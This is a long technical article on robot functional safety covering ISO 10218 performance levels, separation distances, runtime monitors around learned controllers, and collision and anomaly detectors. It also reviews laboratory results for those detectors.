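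The 2011 edition required nearly the same reliability of every safety function, performance level d (PL d) on a scale from a to e. The new Part 2 lists a default level for each function, according to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, written by a member of the standards committee. The default is PL d for a protective stop and for the reduced-speed function, which holds the robot to 250 millimetres per second or less, and PL c for an emergency stop. A designer may depart from these defaults after a more thorough risk assessment.

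Part 1 also introduces a class of very weak robots that usually need only PL b. ELE Times gives the limits for this class as 10 kilograms, 250 millimetres per second and 50 newtons. The European Commission listed both parts in the EU's Official Journal on 7 September 2026, so robots that comply with them are now presumed to meet the corresponding requirements of the Machinery Directive.

### What the certificate proves

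Each performance level (PL) stands for a range of dangerous failures per hour, meaning failures that would keep the monitor from stopping the robot when it should. PL d allows fewer than one per million hours, and PL e fewer than one per ten million. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) lists the inputs to the calculation: the circuit's structure, including any redundancy; the average time before a channel fails dangerously; the diagnostic coverage, which is the share of dangerous failures that self-checks detect; and the protection against causes that disable both channels at once.

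For example, suppose either of two channels can stop the robot, and each fails dangerously once in a million hours on average. If 10% of these failures hit both channels together, shared causes alone disable the stop about 0.1 times per million hours. The stop also fails if one channel fails unnoticed and the other fails later. Over a 20-year life without self-checks, such failures add about 0.14 per million hours. If self-checks promptly catch 99% of dangerous failures, they add only 0.0014. The total drops from 0.24 to just over 0.1, which still narrowly misses PL e. Better self-checks would hardly reduce it further, because nearly all the remaining failures have shared causes.

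Real components can do much better. Ding and colleagues at Siemens cite a company reference design for an emergency stop. Its button and input checks account for about 0.9 dangerous failures per billion hours and its safety controller for 5, which together make one dangerous failure in about 170 million hours.

The requirement for robots is looser. A draft of the new edition accepted a circuit without redundancy if it had fewer than 4.43 dangerous failures per ten million hours, according to *The new robotics standard ISO 10218* (2024), an interview with two specialists at the controller manufacturer KEBA. At that limit, a robot running continuously would have one dangerous failure every 258 years or so on average, and a thousand robots would have about four a year. A failure matters only if the robot needs to stop before someone repairs the fault.

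The calculation ignores nuisance trips. A broken wire that stops the robot counts as a safe failure, however often it happens. Measures that reduce dangerous failures can add stops, because a robot with two safety channels halts whenever either one trips or the two disagree. In Ding and colleagues' test cell, the robot also stops when its wireless safety link drops out. A poor radio connection could therefore halt production many times a day without affecting the performance level.

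The failure rate also does not depend on whether the limit is right. If the installer sets the arm beside the fence to trip at 89 degrees instead of 60, a PL e monitor will reliably enforce the wrong limit. ISO covers this separately, in a clause of Part 2 on verifying the settings of safety functions. That check depends on the installer's measurements and knowledge of where people stand and what the robot carries.

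### How far away a person must be

Speed and separation monitoring stops the robot before a person can reach it. The protective separation distance is the smallest gap that still leaves enough time for this. *Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells*, by Marvel and Norcross of the US standards institute NIST, discusses the formula from ISO/TS 15066 in detail. In its simple form, it is

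S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

The table calculates this for a robot that moves towards a person at 1.0 metre per second, reacts in 0.1 seconds and brakes in 0.3 seconds. The person walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) explains that designers must assume this walking speed if no sensor measures it. The last column shows the result with a filter that delays the alarm by 0.2 seconds.

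| Term | Meaning | Without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| S_h | Person's movement until the robot stands still | 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 m | 1.6 × 0.6 = 0.96 m |
| S_r | Robot's movement during the reaction time | 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.10 m | 1.0 × 0.3 = 0.30 m |
| S_s | Robot's movement while braking | 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 m | 0.15 m |
| Sum | | 0.89 m | 1.41 m |
| C | How far a person can reach into the sensed area before detection | added | added |
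| Z_d, Z_r | Errors in the measured positions of person and robot | added | added |

The braking term uses half the robot's speed because that is its average speed if it slows to a stop at a constant rate. *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance between a Human and a Robot* makes the same simplification and counts the sensor's delay as part of the reaction time.

The person walks 0.64 of the 0.89 metres, so the stopping time matters more than the robot's speed. The filter that removes false alarms adds 0.52 metres, because the person and robot approach each other at 2.6 metres per second for another 0.2 seconds. Even the rule that waits for ten bad readings at 100 readings a second would add 0.26 metres. If the cell has no room for the extra distance, the robot has to slow down. Assuming that braking time shrinks in proportion to speed, the robot with the filter could move at only about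 0.48 metres per second, roughly half its original speed, to stay within 0.89 metres.

Published examples need checking against the robot's actual braking. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* gives a separation distance of only 0.236 metres for a Universal Robots UR10e moving at 5 metres per second. The example assumes a reaction time of 4 milliseconds, a stopping time of 100 milliseconds and a stopping distance of 50 millimetres, and leaves out the intrusion distance C and the error in the person's position. But an arm that brakes evenly from 5 metres per second in 100 milliseconds travels 250 millimetres. Stopping within 50 millimetres would take a deceleration of about 25 times gravity. The figures are settings a user can enter, and the arm could meet them all only by moving much more slowly. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) used a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and a stopping time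 of 0.43 seconds, and the person's movement alone accounted for 0.85 metres.

### A simple monitor around an untrusted controller

A certified monitor needs a limit on missed detections, but the conformal thresholds described earlier limit only false alarms.

Neural networks also fail differently from relays. Relays wear out at a rate that manufacturers can measure over many switching cycles, but a network can miss the same hazard every time on faultless hardware, and a second copy in a redundant channel would miss it too. The network's computing time is another problem. According to *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework*, ISO 13849-1, which defines the performance levels, and the general functional-safety standard IEC 61508 require validated worst-case times for the reaction-time terms, so an average measured in the laboratory isn't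 enough.

Engineers therefore usually leave the learned part uncertified and add simpler safeguards around it. In the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, a complex controller runs the machine while a simple monitor checks that the machine's state is safe. If it isn't, the monitor switches control to a trusted fallback, which may simply brake. ASTM F3269, an aviation standard, describes a similar arrangement called run-time assurance. An aircraft can use a function too complex to verify fully if engineers have verified the monitor and the backup.

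The monitor has to switch to the fallback early enough for it to succeed. For example, a joint that must not pass 90 degrees might have a top speed of 100 degrees per second, a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and a braking deceleration of 250 degrees per second squared. At top speed it covers 10 degrees during the reaction time and 20 while braking, so the monitor must switch by 60 degrees.

Because the controller is untrusted, the monitor must allow for the joint accelerating during the reaction time. If the joint is moving at 50 degrees per second and the motor can raise that to 100 in 0.1 seconds, the joint covers 7.5 degrees before braking begins and 20 more afterwards. The monitor must then switch at 62.5 degrees. Without the acceleration, the overrun would be only 10 degrees and the monitor could switch at 80. Switching at the earlier angle keeps the joint within its limit whatever the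 controller commands, as long as the sensors are correct and the brakes perform as assumed. Worn brakes or a heavier load than expected would invalidate the calculation.

The same reasoning applies to the distance to a person. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) describes methods that calculate every position the robot and nearby people could reach in the time available, overestimating the range rather than underestimating it. The robot can keep working when a person is only about 0.2 metres away, provided that sensors track the person's posture continuously. Because the methods overestimate, the robot may stop for movements that people could make but rarely do.

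A learned anomaly detector can still run alongside the certified monitor. It may slow the robot or stop it earlier, but it must not raise a certified limit or cancel a stop. Ding and colleagues treated their robot's obstacle detector this way, which uses a laser scanner to avoid collisions. They left it out of the safety calculation because they had not established its reliability or its independence from the rest of the system.

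### Should learned monitors count towards safety?

One argument for counting learned monitors in a safety assessment is that they may catch hazards that simple limits can't detect. A part may slip from a gripper while every speed and force stays within range, and a laser scanner can't tell a crouching worker from a crate. If a learned monitor catches most such cases, an assessment that ignores it overstates the risk and may lead designers to use unnecessary fences and low speeds.

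A modest credit would also need fairly little test data. If a monitor detects 29 independent hazardous events in a row, testers can be 95% confident that it misses no more than one in ten. To show that it misses no more than one in a thousand, they would need nearly 3,000 detections without a miss.

However, those numbers are valid only if the test events resemble those in service. Engineers can list the ways a relay fails and test each one, but nobody has a comparable list of what a camera may see in a factory over ten years. The earlier results may also no longer hold each time the network is retrained. If the monitor uses the same camera as the policy that moves the robot, both may miss the same transparent obstacle.

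If stopping is safe, a learned monitor that only adds stops can't make the certified limits less effective. But if a designer uses the monitor to justify raising the arm's speed from 0.25 to 1.0 metre per second, each miss exposes a person to 16 times the kinetic energy. Giving the monitor credit for extra stops therefore seems reasonable after realistic tests, but there is much less support for using it to justify relaxing a certified limit.

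### When cutting the power is dangerous

All these designs need a safe state, the condition in which the machine does the least harm. For most factory arms this is a standstill with the power off, but cutting the power can make a magnetic gripper drop its workpiece. A vertical axis that falls freely for the 0.1 seconds its brake takes to close drops about 5 centimetres. In the European edition of Part 1, CEN's *EN ISO 10218-1* (2025), a table links the EU's requirements on power failure to the clauses on holding position and on loss of power. According to IBF Solutions, the new edition also requires a normal stop, for instance at the end of a shift, that doesn't accidentally release the load.

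A multi-rotor drone falls as soon as its motors stop. From 30 metres it would hit the ground at about 24 metres per second, ignoring air resistance. Its fallback therefore has to be a controlled landing, a hover or a parachute. The best choice depends on what lies below and on the battery, because a drone that hovers with an almost empty battery will soon fall anyway.

Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, warns that stopping a physical action midway can create risks in industrial tasks too. He recommends defining an approved way to exit each action in advance, then withdrawing the robot's permission to act at random moments and checking whether it exits that way.

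The problem is hardest for walking humanoids, because cutting the power makes them fall. Ding and colleagues studied this with a Unitree G1 humanoid carrying small cubes between two stations in a partly enclosed 3 by 1.5 metre cell. A light curtain guarded the open side. When someone crossed it or pressed the emergency stop, a safety controller sent a wireless stop command to the robot, which then had to come to a balanced stand.

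Ding and colleagues could use established methods to analyse everything up to the stop command. The remaining step depended on the robot's balancing software, which ran on a computer without a safety rating, so they could not assign that step a failure rate. In the Siemens reference design, two contactors carry out this step by cutting the power. If the humanoid fell in one of every 1,000 stops and stopped ten times a day, it would fall about once every 100 days, however reliable the light curtain was.

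The paper tentatively compares the humanoid's stop to category 1, though the stop is arguably closer to category 2 as long as the motors stay on to keep the robot balanced. The paper notes that a firm classification depends on whether and when the power goes off.

Stopping mid-step is harder still, because the robot is on one foot and may have to put the other down before it can stand still. Ding and colleagues cite a neural monitor that predicts whether a humanoid can still stop safely and intervenes before that becomes impossible. They think it provides some confidence, but not a guarantee that an assessor could certify. The case for learned monitors is strongest here, because no fixed limit on joint speed or position can show whether a walking robot will keep its balance.

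Mint's report from an automation fair in Chicago describes several responses that manufacturers presented in 2026. The German company Neura Robotics designed its 80-kilogram humanoid, 4NE1, to try to regain its balance after a fault such as an unresponsive knee and, if that fails, to collapse onto itself. A humanoid 1.8 metres tall that topples stiffly can hit someone 1.8 metres away, so folding up on the spot would greatly reduce the danger area. This account relies on the founder's description, and a robot with a failed knee would have to collapse using whatever joints still work.

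Nvidia announced a safety system for humanoids, based on its Blackwell chips, that interprets sensor data and stops the robot when conditions become unsafe. Amit Goel, a senior director at Nvidia, said that the "safety brain" and the "functional brain" need to exchange information often, and that the company's software lets both run together. This exchange could prevent needless stops, because the safety system would have more information about the task. But running both together also makes the monitor less separate from the software it supervises, so an assessor would need evidence that a fault in one can't disable the other. Fort Robotics combines information from several sources, which can include sensors around the workspace.

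Other companies avoid the problem by building robots without legs. Dexmate puts its robots' battery and electronics in a wheeled base, which keeps the centre of mass low, so the robot stays upright without active balancing. Cutting the power is then much less likely to make it fall, though it could keep rolling or drop its load.

Standards for walking robots lag behind these products. ISO 10218 does not cover robots in places open to the public or the hazards that arise when a robot moves on a mobile platform. According to Mint, an ISO panel is examining what happens when a humanoid loses stability, and it expects to publish a standard by mid-2028. In the meantime, companies can put a barrier between humanoids and people, as at the auto-parts factory where Agility's robots work inside a Plexiglas cage.

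## Laboratory tests on robots: contact and departures from learned motion

Researchers test monitors by making robots hit obstacles, or by setting up faults such as a missing screw, and measuring whether the monitor raises an alarm and how quickly. They run these tests because a low rate of hardware failures does not show that a monitor will recognise a collision.

### The momentum observer

Many robot arms have no force sensors along their links, so the monitor has to work out an outside force from joint angles and motor currents. For a single joint, the equation of motion is

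I·a = T_motor − T_gravity − T_friction + T_ext

where I is the joint's inertia, a its angular acceleration, T_motor the motor torque, and T_ext the torque from an outside contact. The other two terms are the torques needed to overcome gravity and friction.

Solving this equation for T_ext is called the direct method. It needs the acceleration, but joint sensors measure only the angle, so the acceleration must be calculated by taking differences between readings twice, which magnifies any noise. For a simulation in *Fast Contact Detection via Fusion of Joint and Inertial Sensors*, Mohammad, Piosik and colleagues (2025) assume that each angle reading has random noise of 0.0004 degrees. At 1,000 readings a second, this becomes an acceleration error of about 980 degrees per second squared. With an inertia of 1 kilogram metre squared, this error looks like an outside torque of 17 newton-metres.

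The momentum observer avoids the problem by using the joint's angular momentum, p, which is its inertia times its speed. Johnston, Shihora and Simaan (2025), in *A Modal-Space Formulation for Momentum Observer Contact Estimation and Effects of Uncertainty*, credit the method to De Luca and Mattone, who published it in 2003. Torque changes momentum, so the monitor adds up the known torques over time and compares the result with the momentum it measures. The residual r is the difference multiplied by a gain K:

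r = K · [p(t) − p(0) − ∫ (T_motor − T_gravity − T_friction + r) dt]

The speed requires only one difference between angle readings, and acceleration doesn't appear at all. The residual is also part of the sum on the right, because otherwise a steady push would make it grow without limit. Differentiating both sides and inserting the equation of motion gives

dr/dt = K · (T_ext − r)

The residual therefore moves towards the true external torque and covers 63% of the distance in time 1/K. If nothing touches the arm and the model is exact, the residual stays at zero.

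In an arm with several joints, the inertia becomes a matrix that depends on posture, and extra terms describe how moving joints act on each other. Each joint has its own residual. A contact changes the residuals of the joints between the base and the contact point, while those further out stay near zero, according to *Real Time Collision Detection and Identification for Robotic Manipulators* (2018). For example, a push on the forearm changes the residuals at the shoulder and elbow but not at the wrist. A force whose line of action passes through a joint's axis produces no torque about that axis, so that joint's residual doesn't change.

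### The choice of gain

The table continues the example with an inertia of 1 kilogram metre squared and angle noise of 0.0004 degrees. The contact produces a constant torque of 20 newton-metres, and the threshold is 10 newton-metres.

| Gain K (per second) | Time constant 1/K | Time to reach the threshold | Noise in the residual (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 ms | 35 ms | 0.2 N·m |
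| 100 | 10 ms | 7 ms | 1.0 N·m |
| 500 | 2 ms | 1.4 ms | 6.4 N·m |

At a gain of 500, noise alone pushes about 6% of samples over the threshold, so the monitor would raise false alarms many times a second. At a gain of 20, the noise is harmless, but the observer responds so slowly that the residual peaks at only 3.6 newton-metres during a 10-millisecond contact, and the monitor misses the contact.

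Errors in the model also limit how low the threshold can be. Johnston and colleagues built an observer for a continuum robot, a flexible arm that bends along its length. After they calibrated its stiffness and friction, the simulated tip position still differed from the measured one by 7% to 12% of the segment's length, depending on the direction. They therefore calculated how much the known uncertainty in shape and speed could change the residual, and used that as the threshold. Below it, a light contact looks the same as a model error. They also restarted the sum at intervals, because small errors otherwise build up until they cause a false alarm.

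### A test with an added inertial sensor

Mohammad and colleagues went back to the direct method but measured the acceleration instead of calculating it from angles. They used a parallel robot, in which three legs connect motors on the base to a single platform, and mounted an inertial sensor (an accelerometer and gyroscope) on the platform. The sensor and its electronics cost less than €100. A Kalman filter, which weights each measurement according to its expected noise, combined the sensor's readings with the joint angles. One sensor is enough because the platform's motion determines how all three legs move, whereas an ordinary arm usually needs one on each link.

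The robot moved at up to 0.8 metres per second and hit a traffic cone fixed to its base. The cone touched the platform or one of a leg's two links, or became clamped in the leg. For each method, Mohammad and colleagues set the threshold at twice the highest force or torque the method had estimated during a run without contact. The table gives detection times in milliseconds, and a dash means no detection.

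| Method | Force threshold (N) | Torque threshold (N·m) | Platform collision | First-link collision | Second-link collision | Clamping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observer, K = 20 | 13 | 0.8 | 12 | 14 | 34 | 41 |
| Observer, K = 100 | 22 | 2 | 6 | 10 | 24 | 41 |
| Observer, K = 135 | 29 | 2.6 | 6 | 10 | 25 | 47 |
| Observer, K = 200 | 43 | 3.8 | 6 | 11 | – | – |
| Observer, K = 500 | 108 | 9.2 | 6 | – | – | – |
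| Inertial sensor | 29 | 2.2 | 3 | 6 | 17 | 39 |

Raising the gain from 20 to 100 halved the delay for the platform collision. Higher gains did not reduce it further because they also increased the noise, which required a higher threshold. At a gain of 500, the observer detected only one of the four contacts. The dashes may somewhat exaggerate the loss of detection at high gains, because the observer with a gain of 20 stopped the robot in these tests, and the force may have stopped rising before reaching the higher thresholds.

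The inertial sensor was fastest in every case. The paper's headline figure, a detection time up to 50% shorter, comes from the platform collision. For clamping, the sensor was only 2 milliseconds faster than the best observer.

A person hit by the robot would feel much more force than the threshold. *Towards Human-Robot Collaboration with Parallel Robots by Kinetostatic Analysis, Impedance Control* (2023), an earlier test of the same robot, used a threshold of 12 newtons and detected contacts after 9 to 58 milliseconds. In a platform collision at up to 0.9 metres per second, the alarm came within 10 milliseconds, but the measured force still reached 80 newtons. Mohammad and colleagues note that their thresholds for the inertial sensor are below the contact limits in ISO/TS 15066, which they give as 110 to 420 newtons. That comparison leaves out the rise in force between the alarm and the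 moment the robot stops.

The laboratory results were also worse than the simulated ones. In simulation, thresholds of 7.5 newtons and 0.5 newton-metres were enough, and the alarm for a platform collision came after 1 millisecond. On the real robot, the thresholds had to be about four times as high because of unmodelled effects. The table reports only one detection time for each type of contact. The test doesn't measure how often the monitor would raise false alarms over a working day.

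### Thresholds that vary with speed and posture

Errors in the friction and inertia terms usually make the residual larger when the arm moves fast. A fixed threshold has to be above the largest residual that occurs without contact, so it is higher than necessary when the arm moves slowly. Suppose that the residual without contact reaches 2 newton-metres at standstill and 9 at 2 radians per second, the arm's full speed. A fixed threshold would have to be about 10. A threshold of 3 plus 3.5 times the speed would also be 10 at full speed, but only 4.75 at 0.5 radians per second. At 0.5 radians per second, a push of 6 newton-metres would trip only the varying threshold. A push of 12 would trip both, but with a gain of 100 the residual would take 18 milliseconds to cross the fixed threshold and 5 to cross the varying one.

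*Collision detection and identification for a legged manipulator* (2022) reports a gain of similar size on a real walking robot with an arm on its back. A varying threshold detected collisions 14 milliseconds sooner on average than a fixed one while the robot stood in place, moving its arm and carrying a payload missing from its model. The varying threshold depended on the commanded joint speed and on how much the force estimate fluctuated. The fixed threshold also had to allow for trotting, when the feet hit the ground and shake the arm. A varying threshold is least sensitive when the arm moves fastest, so it may miss a light touch then, although it will still detect a hard impact.

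Posture matters most when a monitor checks raw torque instead of a residual. Holding 5 kilograms one metre from the shoulder takes about 49 newton-metres, but holding it 30 centimetres away, with the arm folded, takes only about 15. With a fixed limit of 55, the folded arm could push against an obstacle with an extra 40 newton-metres before the monitor reacted. In *Model-free robot anomaly detection*, Hornung, Urbanek and colleagues object to fixed limits in general because the normal range depends strongly on the arm's posture, and limits wide enough to prevent frequent false alarms are unacceptably wide.

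### How a manufacturer sets the threshold

A user who buys a robot controller usually has neither a characterised model error nor a probability distribution. SEW-EURODRIVE's *Determining the collision threshold values*, a manual page from a German drive manufacturer, describes a procedure based on recordings:

1. Run the real program and let the controller record the largest deviation between the setpoints and the actual values. The robot should repeat its path at least five times, and ideally far more often.
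2. Add a tolerance to the recorded maximum and enter the result as the threshold.
3. Let the robot work continuously without collisions, and raise the threshold whenever it reports one.
4. Provoke a collision with a workpiece. If the monitor does not detect it, call the manufacturer's service department.

The sixth run has a 1 in 6 chance of exceeding the highest of the first five, by the ranking argument used for conformal prediction. The tolerance must therefore prevent most of the false alarms, but the page gives no value for it. If the tolerance is too small, the trial in continuous operation corrects it.

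Each false alarm during that trial raises the threshold, and only the provoked collision shows whether it has become too high. Detecting one hard collision is little evidence that the monitor would detect a softer contact elsewhere on the arm. The manual recommends keeping the values as low as possible. It warns that suitable values vary greatly with the payload and with the accuracy of the model's inertias, and that the monitor may fail to detect a collision as a result. Mechanical play causes jolts that look like collisions. If the user can't remove the play, the manual recommends raising the threshold, which makes the monitor less sensitive on a worn machine.

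### Collisions of a walking robot

A walking robot's feet hit the ground at every step, so the monitor has to distinguish this normal contact from a foot catching on an obstacle. In *Simultaneous Collision Detection and Force Estimation for Dynamic Quadrupedal Locomotion*, Zhou, Di Cairano and colleagues (2025) compared four observers on a model of the Unitree A1, a four-legged robot. They used simulation because the real robot can't measure the true contact forces. The simulated robot trotted into rigid blocks at 0.5 metres per second, and the comparison covered 89 collisions.

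The basic version was the momentum observer described above. A second version added a Kalman filter, and a third also estimated the foot's contact force from the motor torques. Zhou and colleagues propose a version that runs three Kalman filters at once. One assumes that the foot is swinging freely, one that it is standing, and one that it has hit something. The observer assigns each assumption a probability based on how well it fits the measurements. A mainly vertical force suggests standing, and a mainly horizontal one suggests a collision.

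| | Basic observer | With Kalman filter | With added force estimate | With three contact modes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions detected | 74 | 84 | 84 | 85 |
| False positives | 69 | 4 | 10 | 1 |
| Missed collisions | 9 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Average delay (ms) | 15.1 | 13.4 | 24.3 | 14.8 |

(The detected and missed collisions of the basic observer add up to only 83. Zhou and colleagues count early detections as false positives, which may explain the gap.)

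Misses fell from nine to four, and false positives fell from 69 to one. About half of the basic observer's alarms were real, compared with 99% for the version with three modes. Zhou and colleagues had tuned each method's thresholds separately for the best performance, so no choice of threshold would have made the basic observer perform as well as the others. Changing a threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, whereas a score that accounts for the walking cycle reduced both.

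After an alarm, this robot lifts the foot about 10 centimetres higher and keeps walking, because stopping in mid-stride could tip it over. Zhou and colleagues also tested this on the real robot, which walked into the leg of a heavy table at 0.3 to 0.45 metres per second. The monitor detected the collision and the robot stayed upright. Such a collision was hard to distinguish from an ordinary step using the pressure sensor in the foot. The researchers ran this trial as a demonstration and did not measure error rates.

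### Learning from contacts or from normal runs

Contacts are easy to stage, so a neural network can learn to recognise them from examples. Song, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Tactile Gesture Recognition with Built-in Joint Sensors for Industrial Robots*, trained seven networks to detect taps, pushes and grabs on a Franka arm. A glove with pressure sensors recorded when a person actually touched the arm. The networks missed between 0.1% and 4.4% of contacts and detected the rest in 45 to 68 milliseconds on average.

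The networks' false-alarm rates were 2.2% to 6.2% in the arm posture used for training and 4.2% to 8.4% in a new one. The network with the lowest rate in the familiar posture, 2.2%, had a rate of 6.9% in the new one. Networks that received the signals split into overlapping time windows handled the change better. Song and colleagues had already applied a persistence rule, a majority vote over three successive windows, to get these rates. If a monitor made a decision every 70 milliseconds, a rate of 2.2% would still produce about 1,100 false alarms an hour. That might be tolerable in an interface that lets workers guide the robot by touch, but not in a monitor that stops the arm.

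Data on other faults is much harder to collect. Van Dijk (2026), writing about Ford's tools for tightening nuts and bolts, reports that each type of fault is rare and that plants don't always keep process data for long. Hornung and colleagues note that deliberately damaging a robot doesn't reproduce the effects of wear. Many detectors therefore learn only from normal runs and treat anything unfamiliar as an anomaly.

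A hidden Markov model is one way to do this. It divides a task into a series of states, such as approaching, touching and inserting, and learns which readings are typical of each state and which states tend to follow it. The program infers the current state from the readings because it can't observe the state directly. The anomaly score can be the negative log-likelihood of the most recent readings, which rises as they become less probable under the model.

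Each state can then have its own limit, so the threshold follows the progress of the task, much like the time-varying band described earlier. Unlike a band tied to the clock, the threshold still works if the robot takes longer than usual to reach the part.

Daehyung Park and colleagues developed detectors of this kind for assistive robots. In papers from 2016 and 2019, they trained hidden Markov models on several kinds of sensor signals and compared the likelihood with an adaptive threshold, according to *HMM-based anomaly interpretation for intelligent robots in Industry 4.0* (Castellini, Morasso and Farinelli, 2022). Park also worked with Hoshi and Kemp on a neural-network detector for a robot that feeds people.

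Castellini and colleagues used a hidden Markov model to detect abnormal motion in a wheeled robot in a laboratory in Verona. They trained it on two normal trips of 32 seconds each and tested it on a trip in which the robot turned off its route after 11 seconds and headed for a window. The score measured how far the distribution of the last 20 readings was from the one the model predicted. The method flagged 88% of the abnormal readings and no normal ones. These figures come from a single incident, after the researchers had tuned the settings.

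The test was more informative about the cause of the fault. The scores for the left and central laser signals rose first. The score for the right laser rose about two seconds later, and the score for the robot's position rose another two seconds after that. The operators then remembered that a curtain had covered the window during the training trips but not during the test. The laser had probably measured distances through the glass. Nobody had planned this fault. A monitor that checked only position would have reacted about four seconds later.

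### Autoencoders and reconstruction error

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input into a few numbers and then reconstructs the input from them. During training on normal runs, it learns the relationships between the signals. If a fault breaks one of these relationships, the reconstruction is poor. The anomaly score is the difference between the input and its reconstruction.

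In a simple linear version, the program describes a joint's commanded and measured motor currents by their average, which is enough because the two are equal in a healthy joint. If both are 3 amperes, the average is 3 and the program reconstructs both correctly. If the command is 2 amperes and the measured current is 6, the program reconstructs both as 4, an error of 2 amperes for each. The two readings may both be well within their usual ranges, so separate limits on them would raise no alarm.

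Such a detector can only find faults that disturb the signals it receives. Hornung and colleagues give the related example of a model that covers only joint and hand positions. If a gear slips and the controller compensates with more current, the positions still match the model and the fault continues until it causes further damage.

Some detectors estimate the probability of the readings instead of reconstructing them. *The voraus-AD Dataset for Anomaly Detection* introduced public recordings from a robot arm and a detector called MVT-Flow. MVT-Flow uses a normalizing flow, a network that transforms complicated data into a simple distribution whose probabilities are easy to calculate. Its AUROC was 6.2% higher than that of earlier methods. The recordings are of a pick-and-place task, which involves less contact with the surroundings than assembly does, and detection is less accurate during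 contact.

### Plugging, screwing and polishing

In *Anomaly detection for generic failure monitoring in robotic assembly, screwing and manipulation* (2025; journal version 2026), Grambow, Fenner and colleagues tested the same type of autoencoder on three industrial tasks that involve a lot of contact. In the cabling task, a Franka arm run by a learned policy pushed a plug onto a connector on an electric stove. In the other two tasks, Universal Robots arms polished aluminium castings and drove screws into a battery housing.

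| | Cabling | Screwing | Polishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal runs | 20 | 140 | 30 |
| Runs with a staged fault | 50 | 40 | 50 |
| Average length of a normal run | 43.1 s | 17.2 s | 39.0 s |

The inputs included the tool's speed and the forces on it, sampled 500 times a second. The autoencoder reconstructed short overlapping windows of these signals. For each signal, Grambow and colleagues set the threshold at the largest average reconstruction error in any window from normal runs not used in training. The monitor raised an alarm when the error for any signal exceeded its threshold.

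They then compared this threshold with the best possible one for each fault, which they could find only because they had recordings of the faults.

| Task and fault | AUROC | F1, threshold from normal runs | F1, best threshold for the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cabling: person pushes the arm | 1.00 | 54% | 99% |
| Cabling: misaligned plug | 0.98 | 72% | 75% |
| Cabling: displaced workpiece | 0.78 | 21% | 52% |
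| Cabling: wrong connector | 0.98 | 71% | 81% |
| Cabling: missing plug | 0.99 | 89% | 100% |
| Screwing: missing screw | 0.52 | 77% | 88% |
| Screwing: blocked hole | 0.96 | 67% | 93% |
| Screwing: screwdriver misses the hole | 0.97 | 58% | 87% |
| Screwing: hole without a thread | 0.84 | 53% | 68% |
| Polishing: person pushes the arm | 0.93 | 39% | 82% |
| Polishing: rough surface | 0.27 | 38% | 93% |
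| Polishing: wrong sandpaper | 0.14 | 44% | 93% |
| Polishing: displaced part | 0.37 | 33% | 95% |
| Polishing: simulated defect | 0.71 | 56% | 57% |

The autoencoder separated four of the five cabling faults almost perfectly from normal operation, but it detected a missing screw no better than guessing. For three polishing faults, the AUROC was well below 0.5, so the faulty windows typically had smaller errors than the normal ones. Grambow and colleagues attribute the poor results to the large variation in force during normal polishing. That alone should give values near 0.5, so these faults probably also made the signals easier to reconstruct. Reversing the score would raise the AUROC for the wrong sandpaper from 0.14 to 0.86. But an engineer without fault data wouldn't know to do this, and it would leave the monitor almost unable to detect a person pushing the arm.

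In several rows, AUROC was high but F1 was low. When a person pushed the arm in the cabling task, the anomaly score separated normal from abnormal cases perfectly (AUROC 1.00), but the threshold set from normal runs gave an F1 of only 54%. The best threshold gave an F1 of 99%, so the low F1 came from a poorly placed threshold.

Some faults are brief, which also lowers F1. Suppose a 43-second run contains a one-second disturbance. At 500 windows a second, about 500 windows are abnormal and 21,000 are normal. If the monitor flags every abnormal window and 2% of the normal ones, it raises 420 false alarms. Only 54% of the flagged windows are then abnormal, and F1 is 70%, although the AUROC may be 0.99. A single reading above the threshold flags a whole window, which adds to the false alarms.

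F1 can also be misleadingly high. For the wrong sandpaper, the best threshold gave an F1 of 93% even though the anomaly score ranked most cases the wrong way round. Such a fault lasts for most of the run, and if 87% of the windows are abnormal, a monitor that always raises the alarm gets an F1 of 93%. Grambow and colleagues suspect that F1 gives too little weight to false positives here, and they call for better measures.

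The detection times also need to be read with caution. With the best thresholds, average latency ranged from 0 to 182 milliseconds. It was only 3 milliseconds for a push on the arm during cabling, but an operator had marked the start of each fault by hand, which is hardly accurate to a few milliseconds. Where false alarms were common, the monitor may also have raised one by chance just as the fault began.

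More training data did not always improve detection. Grambow and colleagues trained the network on between 2 and 20 cabling runs and tested each version on all the cabling faults. The AUROC rose from 0.73 with 2 runs to 0.86 with 10, then fell to 0.78 with 15 or 20. They suggest that the later runs may have been of lower quality or more varied. A network that has learned to reconstruct more varied runs may also reconstruct some faults well.

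### False alarms when the robot starts elsewhere

When the monitor ran online, it stopped the arm at the first alarm, and changes in the starting pose caused false alarms. The cabling model's inputs included the tool's position. If all recorded runs begin near the same point, a start a few centimetres away produces positions the network has not learned to reconstruct, even though the robot can still complete the task. Grambow and colleagues propose thresholds that depend on the stage of the task, since forces vary more during contact than in free motion. These thresholds would not solve the false alarms caused by an unfamiliar start unless the recordings included more starting poses.

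The small number of runs would cause false alarms even without such changes. With 20 recorded runs, a new normal run has a 1 in 21 chance of exceeding the highest error recorded for a given signal. The cabling monitor used 11 signals, each with its own threshold, so the chance of exceeding at least one threshold could be as high as 11 in 21, or 52%. It will be lower in practice because the signals are related and often exceed their thresholds together. Adding a tolerance would reduce the chance further, but Grambow and colleagues note that this makes the monitor less sensitive to real failures.

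### From an hour of recordings to months of service

The normal runs in the three tasks last about 74 minutes in total. The screwing task has the most runs, 140. Even if a monitor raised no false alarms in 140 new runs, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 2% per run, at 95% confidence. At 17 seconds per run, that is more than four false alarms an hour. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one per eight-hour shift would take about 5,000 runs, or 24 hours of work, without a false alarm.

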